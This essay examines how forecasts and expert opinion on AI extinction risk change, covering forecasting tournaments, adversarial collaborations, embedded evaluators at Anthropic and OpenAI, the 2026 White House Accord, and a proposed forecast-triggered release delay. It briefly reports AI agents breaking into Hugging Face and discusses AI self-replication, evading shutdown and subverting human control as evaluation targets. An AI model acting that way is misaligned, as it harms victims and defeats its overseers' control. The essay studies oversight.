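The weight a person gives to advice is 0 if they ignore it, 1 if they adopt it fully, and 0.5 if they split the difference. A leader who believes the risk is 0.4% and sees a pooled forecast of 3% would need to give the forecast a weight of about 0.23 to reach the 1% threshold.

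### How people weigh advice

In the laboratory, people on average give advice more weight than that. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 sets of experimental data covering 17,296 people. On average, participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser seemed poor, 37% when they knew nothing about the adviser, and 48% when the adviser seemed good. Few individuals move by the average amount, though. *Strategies for Revising Judgment* (Soll and Larrick, 2009) found that people often keep their own estimate or switch to the adviser's instead of combining the two.

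Giving another person's estimate 37% of the weight loses very little accuracy compared with weighting both estimates equally. Suppose two people are equally accurate and their errors are independent. Averaging their estimates halves the expected squared error. A person who gives the other's estimate 37% of the weight gets 93% of that reduction, while one who gives it 5% gets only 19%.

Experience can make people less receptive to advice. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that professionals who make forecasts regularly relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. People's minds are also easier to change in a typical advice experiment, because their reputations don't depend on the quantities they estimate. AI researchers asked about extinction have often held a view for years and chosen a career partly because of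 it.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether argument could bring such people closer to agreement. From June to October 2022, 169 forecasters (80 superforecasters and 89 experts) estimated the dangers from AI, nuclear war, engineered diseases and other causes (Karger, 2023, *Forecasting existential risks*).

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the four stages of forecasting. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after a discussion. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for more debate and another revision. In the last stage, everyone saw the forecasts and discussions of the other groups and could revise once more.

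Participants could win money for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, for predicting what others would forecast, and for writing explanations that persuaded people. They typically spent dozens of hours on the task. At the end, the median AI expert still gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Astral Codex Ten explains that extinction here meant a population below 5,000. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

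The organisers had expected discussion to bring the two sides together. Morris reports that participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning on the questions that had divided them most. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* adds that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

Several participants blamed the format in comments on the announcement. One had never seen people change their minds much in written comment threads and had wanted to set up calls. Another often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by then. A third suspected that strong team identities made people stubborn. The superforecaster Peter McCluskey thought 59 questions spread the debate too thinly and would have preferred to focus on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman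 abilities. Half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

The tournament could also have missed some of the effect of seeing other people's forecasts. The background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%, so participants who read it before answering had already seen other people's numbers. Presentation can change estimates a lot. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to about one in 15 million when the question used odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. Experts who regularly think about probabilities are probably less easily swayed, but some may have adjusted to the published figures before giving their first forecasts.

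### Twenty-two people who disagreed

In April and May 2023, the same institute tried again with fewer people and more help. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had each put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Several of them had been recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

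Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's view. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and intervened when written discussions became hostile. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned outside specialists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

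All of them estimated the risk that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined such a catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the human population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
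| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

If we treat each group's first median as advice to the other, the concerned group gave the sceptics' advice a weight of 20%, and the sceptics gave the concerned group's advice less than 0.1%. But percentage points understate changes in small probabilities. A sceptic who went from 0.1% to 1% would have raised their forecast tenfold but covered less than 4% of the distance to the concerned group's median. On a log-odds scale, the weights are 5% and 3%, so both groups barely moved. Meeting halfway on that scale would have brought both to about 1.8%.

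The debate achieved less than even these weights suggest. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. Only one gave a reason that sounds like an argument from the debate, about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Another had come to think an AI takeover without a catastrophe was more likely, and the sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

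Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement.

| Explanation | Finding |
|---|---|
| People did not engage properly or misunderstood each other | Moderate evidence against it: each side could state the other's best arguments |
| They expected different things to happen by 2030 | It explains little: the best single question would close about 5% of the gap |
| They had different expectations for the longer term | Substantial support |
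| They saw the world differently in ways that go beyond AI | Support: sceptics assume the world changes slowly and distrust long theoretical arguments |

The evidence that the two groups understood each other is good but not conclusive. Participants wrote down the three best arguments for each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. But people can repeat an argument without understanding it well, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says there is no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement.

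### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on 33 of them, mostly about events before 2030. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

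According to Karger, the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. They were willing to learn, but a consistent sceptic's current estimate limits how much they can expect to change. If someone now puts the risk at 0.1%, the chance that they will later put it at 1% or more cannot exceed 10%, or their present estimate would have to be higher. For the leader who puts the risk at 0.4%, the chance of ever reaching the 1% threshold is at most 40%.

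Rosenberg and colleagues found that theory generally did not move the sceptics, but real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would. OpenAI's agents demonstrated such behaviour when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, although breaking into a company is different from surviving an attempt to shut the agents down. The concerned group would have learned most from progress in alignment research. Few answers would have moved both sides. Answers on popular topics, such as AI's effect on the economy in the next few years, would have done little to move either.

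Both groups would also learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a trusted colleague's change of view suggests that new information has appeared, though it could also be deference. Either way, both groups treat other people's opinions as evidence but give most of the weight to their own side. A pooled forecast made mostly by strangers may therefore do less to change a researcher's mind than seeing two or three respected colleagues change theirs.

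The two camps agreed on more than their headline figures suggest, and they differed far more about when AI would become dangerous than about whether it would. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause a severe outcome in the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the concerned group expected this in 2045.

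People who disagree about a probability can sometimes still agree on what to do. One sceptic thought a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy, because both were far too high to accept. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* makes a similar point about pandemics. In its preferred model, a year of scientific progress is worth having if the viruses that science makes possible add less than 0.12% to everyone's annual risk of death. The tournament's forecasts imply an added risk of 0.002% to 0.04%, which is below that threshold whichever group is right. Disagreement matters when the threshold for a decision lies between the two estimates, as a 1% threshold would with estimates of 0.12% and 20%.

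### An audience at Harvard

Newcomers to the debate are easier to persuade. In March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard arguing that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. He then spent about 35 minutes answering counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's views changed.

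About 180 people attended, and 89 completed a survey both before and afterwards. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies could proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, and the average, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

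| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups had given similar estimates before the event, so the newcomers weren't just catching up with better-informed people. The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. Somebody who knows little about a subject will probably learn more from an hour of discussion than somebody who has studied it for years, which alone could explain the pattern. But only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answer, far too few to show that expertise makes people less worried.

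The audience was unusual because people had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate before it began was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey. No comparison group heard a different talk, so some people may have given higher answers only because they felt the speaker, who was one of the study's two authors, wanted them to. The study measured opinion only on the same evening, so the effect may have faded within weeks.

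The event tested the effect of a speaker's arguments, not of seeing a pooled forecast. In Field's survey of people with a background in machine learning, short written warnings barely changed anyone's opinion. The difference could come from the audience or from the hour of live discussion, and these two explanations can't be separated using either study.

### Telling people what scientists think

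Experiments on other contested subjects come closer to testing the effect of a pooled forecast, because researchers tell people how many scientists agree on a claim and then ask what they believe themselves. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022) combined 43 such experiments on climate change, genetically engineered food and vaccination. A single message raised people's estimate of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 71st percentile. It raised their own belief in the facts by only 0.12 standard deviations, which would move an average person to about the 55th percentile.

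*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in a larger sample of 10,527 people. Messages about the consensus improved people's knowledge of it by 0.47 standard deviations, but strengthened their beliefs about climate change by roughly 0.1 standard deviations or less. People can therefore learn what experts think without changing their own beliefs much.

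AI risk is a harder case than climate change, where a campaigner can say that nearly all climate scientists agree humans are the cause. An honest message about AI would have to include the median researcher's estimate of 5%, along with estimates from some colleagues of almost zero and from others of almost 100%. Readers could find support for nearly any view in that range.

These experiments tested the public, not scientists. A lay person who hears about a scientific consensus learns what better-informed people think. A frontier developer's head of research already knows roughly what colleagues believe, and may consider most of the people in a pool of outside forecasters less well informed. The pool's effect on the researcher's beliefs could be smaller than 0.12, or larger if the researcher respects the pool's record, but the experiments don't show which.

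### What has moved opinion since 2025

Forecasters have changed their forecasts noticeably over longer periods. In the summer of 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked its members to rate AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The panel repeated the question in its eighth wave, in April and May 2026.

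| Group | Average in 2025 | Average in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 levels to 0.17. Both groups moved up, which suggests that most of the change came from something they had all seen. If they had only been adopting each other's views, the experts would have moved down while the superforecasters moved up. The most likely cause is the rapid progress of AI during those nine months, though the superforecasters could also have read the experts' published forecasts and moved towards them. The Forecasting Research Institute has not established why panelists changed their answers.

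The change was also modest. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

Superforecasters have become much less sceptical about AI's abilities. In the 2022 tournament, they expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts said 2030. In spring 2026, the panel's superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. The people and questions differ, but these forecasts give little support to the claim that superforecasters ignore evidence.

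Specialist forecasting groups have moved further. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives new forecast dates for an AI so useful that its developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The group's second-quarter update shortened its forecasts only slightly, but the group became somewhat more confident because its model and evidence had improved.

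The group's forecasts changed greatly on 10 November 2026, in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before that, even the author who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one developer. The same month, Nextgov/FCW reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that another forecasting group, Sentinel, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

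The AI Futures Project said it changed its dates because of evidence, not other people's opinions. But that evidence is an estimate of how much AI helps researchers, so readers who adopt the new dates would be relying on the group's judgement. Sentinel revised its forecast in the same direction, but this is weaker support than a second independent measurement would be, because both groups follow the same developers and can read each other's work. Neither revision was about how dangerous the resulting AI would be.

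Scott Alexander is the clearest example of someone who moved because of other people's forecasts. After seeing the tournament's results, he lowered his estimate from 33% to between 20% and 25%. If we take the middle of that range, he gave the AI experts' 3% a weight of 35%, which is close to the laboratory average. Measured on the logarithm of the odds, the weight was 19%. He also considered a compromise that would let people act on the experts' figure but keep reporting their own, so that others wouldn't count the experts twice, once directly and once through his changed opinion.

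### When reasonable people can keep disagreeing

A famous result suggests that the tournament's participants should have agreed. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people cannot knowingly go on giving different probabilities to the same event if three conditions hold:

- They started with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either received any private information.
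- They both revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.
- Their present estimates are common knowledge: each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

Two people can learn from each other's estimates without sharing their evidence, because each can infer something about the other's evidence from the estimate. In the earlier example, two people each see one flip of a coin with an unknown chance of heads. If one sees heads and says two thirds, and the other sees tails and says one third, each can work out what the other saw, and both change to one half. If both had said two thirds, both would have moved up to three quarters, whereas averaging their estimates would have left them at two thirds.

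People can agree and still be wrong if they share a mistaken prior. If their priors differ, the theorem doesn't apply. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned person puts it at 25%, and they agree that some new discovery is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Multiplying each person's odds by ten takes the sceptic to 1% and the concerned person to 77%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but the gap between them has tripled, from about 25 percentage points to 76.

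Reassuring evidence can bring them closer in percentage points. If the discovery were ten times less likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one, the concerned person's forecast would fall to about 3% and the sceptic's to 0.01%. But whether the evidence is alarming or reassuring, the concerned person's odds stay about 333 times as high as the sceptic's. That ratio can shrink only if they disagreed in advance about how likely some piece of evidence was in either world, and then saw whether it appeared. The tournament offered few such tests, since superforecasters and experts often made similar short-range forecasts. If both sides expect much the same events by 2030, they can't use those events to work out who is right about 2100.

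Some economists and philosophers doubt that different priors justify continued disagreement. A person's prior on AI risk comes from things like their temperament, teachers and friends, and a concerned person with different friends would have had a different prior. Learning that careful people have different priors could therefore be a reason to doubt one's own. Others answer that everyone has to start with some prior, and that nobody can judge all their assumptions without relying on some of them.

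### Reasonable firmness or overconfidence

People can also reasonably stick to their forecasts because they doubt the other side's competence. Field found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were the least worried, and McCluskey thought many superforecasters in the tournament misunderstood recent progress. A sceptic in the 2023 project complained that the concerned group spent too much time with like-minded people, working through scenarios of doom. If these doubts are correct, each side should give the other's views little weight.

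The Forecasting Research Institute later found that the two groups had been about equally accurate on the tournament's short-range questions, which counts against that defence. Nobody knew this in 2022, so it does not show that participants were unreasonable then. But people who still give the other group almost no weight need another reason, such as evidence that their own group understands the long-range danger better.

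Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and felt freer to do so on distant questions, where they were less likely to be embarrassed by their scores. They report that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run. That pattern alone is weak evidence of bias, because someone who expects the danger to arrive in 2045 should also give ordinary forecasts for 2024.

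The same people also overestimated how worried the other participants would be, which is harder to excuse. Someone who expects others to share their fears, and then learns that they don't, has less support for their view than they thought. They should lower their estimate at least a little, unless they had already decided to disregard those people.

Different priors can explain why the sceptics and the concerned group did not reach the same forecast. They explain less well why each side moved so little, with weights of 5% and 3% on the log odds, when the participants stressed how unreliable such long-range forecasts are. Someone who is unsure of their own forecast should give some weight to that of an equally careful person. Both sides therefore seem likely to have been somewhat overconfident, though nobody can say by how much without knowing how well each side judges the long run.

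A better test would give a group of AI researchers the same news and background reading, and show a randomly chosen half of them a pooled forecast as well. Any difference between the two halves would then be the effect of seeing the forecast. If the questions were about the coming year, the organisers could also calculate how much weight on the forecast would have made the researchers most accurate, and compare that with the weight they gave it. Separate trials could tell researchers about the forecasters' past scores. If the scores were good, researchers who had doubted the forecasters' competence should give the forecast more weight, whereas overconfident ones would find a new reason to ignore it.

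The 2023 participants have already committed to a similar test. They recorded how far their estimates should move if particular events happened, and most of those questions will have answers by 2030. Suppose a sceptic said that a dangerous demonstration should raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. If the demonstration happens and they raise it, they had good reasons for holding firm before. If they decide instead that the demonstration did not count, they were probably overconfident. The same is true of a concerned participant who dismisses the evidence when the danger fails to appear.

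## Does a changed consensus reach the people who decide?

A project leader can believe a forecast and still do nothing about it. In the 2000s, some companies began pooling their employees' forecasts, mostly about sales and deadlines, but later stopped even though the forecasts were good.

### Forecasts inside companies

In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied internal markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous "Firm X", which their 2013 draft identifies as Koch Industries. Employees traded on outcomes such as a product's sales and launch date. The markets had few traders and weak incentives, and some traders had a stake in the result. Their forecasts were still more accurate than those of the firms' own experts, with a mean squared error up to 25% lower. With a 25% reduction, if the experts typically missed a sales figure by 10,000 cars, the market would miss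 it by about 8,700.

Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, found that Google's internal prediction markets were too optimistic about the company. New employees tended to be on the optimistic side of trades, and the bias was stronger on days when Google's share price rose. People who sat within a few feet of each other also traded alike. A fast-growing AI developer that pooled its staff's forecasts might get the same bias, which would make its estimates of accidents too low. At Google, experienced and successful traders bet against the bias, which shrank over time. They could learn to do so because they regularly found out whether their forecasts were right, which rarely happens with forecasts about catastrophes.

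The economics blog Marginal Revolution summarised these results in *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015). Robin Hanson commented that whether the markets "worked" depends on what the word means, because the companies had discontinued them. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* also describes a mixed record at Google and many other firms.

Accuracy evidently wasn't enough to keep these markets running, but the studies don't establish why they ended. One likely reason is that a price showing a 20% chance of an on-time launch embarrasses whoever promised the date, and makes it harder to claim later that nobody could have foreseen the delay. Another is that a slightly better sales forecast may not change any decision.

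In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was preparing the Policy Analysis Market, which Hanson had helped to design. Traders would bet on political and military events in the Middle East. On 28 July two senators denounced it as a way to gamble on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before anyone could measure its accuracy. An AI company whose staff bet on whether its product will kill people could expect similar public criticism. Even if no one bet, victims' lawyers could use a written forecast to show that the company knew of the danger.

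### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

The thresholds in developers' safety frameworks mostly concern what a model can do. When a model reaches a threshold, the company must add protections or justify going ahead without them. The company's own leaders have the final say on whether a model has reached one.

Outsiders can disagree with that judgement. One of Anthropic's thresholds serves as an early warning that AI is greatly speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a post quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She wrote that the company seemed to have crossed its "dramatic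 acceleration" threshold, based on her reading of Anthropic's policy and her colleagues' findings.

Those findings came from a longer study, for which Anthropic shared internal data with METR and let it interview staff. METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It concluded that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its own timelines.

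Anthropic's leaders seem to have been less surprised. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, as saying that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. So the study probably changed more minds outside the company than inside it.

Other forecasters can't fully check it, either. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speedup would show competitors how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean outside forecasters have to rely on METR's judgement.

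### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer and can see much of what its employees see. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team such access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction.

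Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risk, needs approval to publish. The consulting firm Accenture, another evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which will pay for the evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

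Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI too, but the four pilots the company announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are narrower than that.

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run so far | One run; a second assessment depends on further agreement |
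| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI also limits whom the evaluators can talk to. If an employee it has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

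Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But it can tell the public when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls its right to explain the limits of its work essential to the pilot. That right makes a restricted investigation much less misleading, because readers can see which questions remain open.

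In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but objects that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. A follow-up that Transluce plans for early 2027 would come closer, because OpenAI intends to share how test results inform its model release decisions. Until someone examines that, outsiders can learn that a test found a problem but not whether the finding changed anything.

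### The Accord and the bills

Six technology executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The executives lead or represent Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended without signing. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

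The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the Accord's text. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works. An independent board committee will receive all their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. But the Accord sets no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company could hire a lenient auditor and still comply.

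The board committee could be the most useful part, since bad news can reach it without going through the chief executive. OpenAI's directors also have a relevant legal duty. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the company promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors would consider only its mission, to benefit all of humanity, when making safety and security decisions. A director who keeps that promise has to consider how an accident would harm the world as well as shareholders.

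Bills in Congress would make some of this compulsory. The July 2026 version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would require larger developers to publish a quarterly assessment of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models and undergo an annual audit. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* adds that the very largest would face a further system of independent audits. Amodei also wants the law to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators.

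Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk assessments but thinks developers could easily game the assessments. He points out on thezvi that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California law and keeps another as its real policy. It is easier for a law to make a company describe its risks than to make it take the description seriously.

The published terms of these frameworks, pilots and agreements don't require anyone to collect a pooled forecast. They rely on tests, audits and the judgement of a few people. A developer could include a forecast in its risk assessment, and embedded evaluators could give the forecasters evidence that outside panels have lacked.

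### Agreement that changes behaviour but not belief

A published forecast or statement can affect leaders who already believed it, because it tells them what others will do. Suppose two developers privately think the danger justifies slowing down. Each values a joint slowdown at 10, racing at 6 whatever its rival does, and slowing alone at 2. If a developer thinks its rival will slow with probability x, slowing is worth

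10x + 2(1 − x),

which is more than 6 only if x is above 50%. A leader who puts x at 30% expects 4.4 from slowing, and races. If a public statement raises x to 70%, slowing is worth 7.6 and the leader slows. The leader's estimate of the danger hasn't changed.

Private assurances may not be enough, because each leader will slow only if they trust the other to slow too. When both sign the same public document, each knows that the other has seen the signatures. This gives them the common knowledge that Aumann's theorem requires, but of intentions instead of probabilities. That may help explain why Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed slower progress within days of Amodei's essay, although the accident that summer had given them other reasons.

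A pooled risk estimate creates only part of the common knowledge needed for a slowdown, because two leaders who both accept a figure of 10% may still expect each other to race. An organiser could also ask each leader, "Would you delay your next model by 60 days if the other four companies did?" and publish the answers. This could backfire, because if only one of the five says yes, everybody learns that a slowdown has little support.

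Talk also can't help if a developer gains by breaking a promise to slow. Suppose that racing is worth 12 to a developer when its rival slows. Each developer then does better by racing, whatever it expects the other to do, so a promise to slow is worth little unless someone can detect and punish those who break it.

### A procedure from question to action

A forecast is more likely to affect a company's decision if the company settles in advance what it will do for each possible result. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 March 2027, but could instead keep it isolated from the open internet for 60 more days while engineers test it.

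Forecasters estimate the probability that, if the company goes ahead as planned, the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses by the end of 2027. OpenAI uses the same thresholds to define a severe incident in its governance framework. A leader who wanted a low estimate could ask only about customers' use of the model, which would have excluded the Hugging Face break-in because it happened during internal testing. The leader could also shorten the period, since an accident is less likely in four months than in ten. To prevent this, an embedded evaluator writes the question, includes internal use and later updates to the model, and decides afterwards whether the event happened.

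The panel has five company employees, five outside specialists and five superforecasters. To keep the company from picking people who worry little about risk, the evaluator draws the names by lot from lists that closed before testing began. Panelists receive the same evidence as the company's safety committee, under a duty of confidentiality, so that the company doesn't show them only the reassuring tests. Employees might lower their answers to please their managers, so panelists send their answers to the evaluator, who gives the company only the median of each group.

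| Group | Forecasts | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 0.5%, 0.8%, 1%, 1.5%, 2% | 1% |
| Outside specialists | 1%, 3%, 5%, 8%, 20% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.3%, 0.6%, 0.9%, 1.2%, 2% | 0.9% |

The pooled forecast depends on the rule used to combine the answers. The median of all fifteen forecasts is 1.2%, the average of the three group medians is 2.3%, and the average of all fifteen is 3.2%. A leader who chose the rule after seeing the answers could choose the result, so the company has to publish the rule first. Here it uses the average of the group medians. Adding ten more employees who all say 1% would lower the median of the whole panel to 1% but leave the average of the group medians at 2.3%. Using medians within the groups also limits the effect of exaggerated answers.

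The 60 days of isolation cost $50 million and would halve the risk of an incident, which would cost the world $5 billion on average. By the inequality from the first section, the isolation is worthwhile if the risk is above $50 million / (0.5 × $5 billion), or 2%. The pooled forecast of 2.3% is just above that.

Someone who wants to release on time could dispute any of these inputs. If the isolation removed only a quarter of the risk, the threshold would be 4%. If the company counted only $500 million of its own losses, the threshold would be 20%. The evaluator therefore estimates how well the isolation works, and the independent board committee approves the other figures and publishes the threshold before the panel starts. Any later change applies only to the next model.

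Because the forecast is above 2%, the isolation starts automatically, without the chief executive's agreement. This removes the easiest way to ignore the result. The board committee can cancel the isolation, but it must publish its reasons within a week. A leader might still comply in name only, for example by giving hundreds of employees an internet-connected copy for "testing", so the evaluator needs enough access to check for this.

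The company could also abolish the whole procedure, just as Anthropic, in February 2026, abandoned its commitment to pause. Promising six months' notice of any change would make that harder, but only a law or a binding contract would stop a company determined to withdraw.

Nobody will find out what would have happened without the isolation. Even if the company had released ten such models on time, each with a 2.3% risk, the chance of any incident would be only 21%. The evaluator therefore adds questions that will be resolved within the next 60 days, such as whether the model will try to leave its test environment, and uses the scores on these questions to choose future panelists. The scores would gradually show who understands the company's models, but they would be weaker evidence of who can predict a disaster.

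The procedure protects the decision from a leader with an interest in the answer. But if employees, specialists and superforecasters all underestimate the danger, the model will still be released on schedule.

### Several companies at once

A developer that isolates its model for 60 days may lose customers to one that doesn't, so it will want its rivals to adopt the same procedure. But the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay products could be one. Citing safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, despite the society's argument that price competition would endanger the public.

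Companies face less legal risk if they decide separately. An independent body could publish each pooled forecast, and each developer could announce its own threshold and what it will do if a forecast exceeds it. Courts generally don't treat similar behaviour as illegal without an agreement, but messages in which rivals promised each other to use the same 2% threshold would be evidence of one. The body running the panels would also have to keep one company's release dates and test results from reaching another.

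An explicit mutual promise would reassure a nervous leader most, but it is also the riskiest step legally. Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need an antitrust exemption before it addresses safety, according to ABC News. That is right if OpenAI chooses to delay by itself. But developers would probably need the government to authorise an agreement or impose the same rule on all of them if each company will delay only if the others do.
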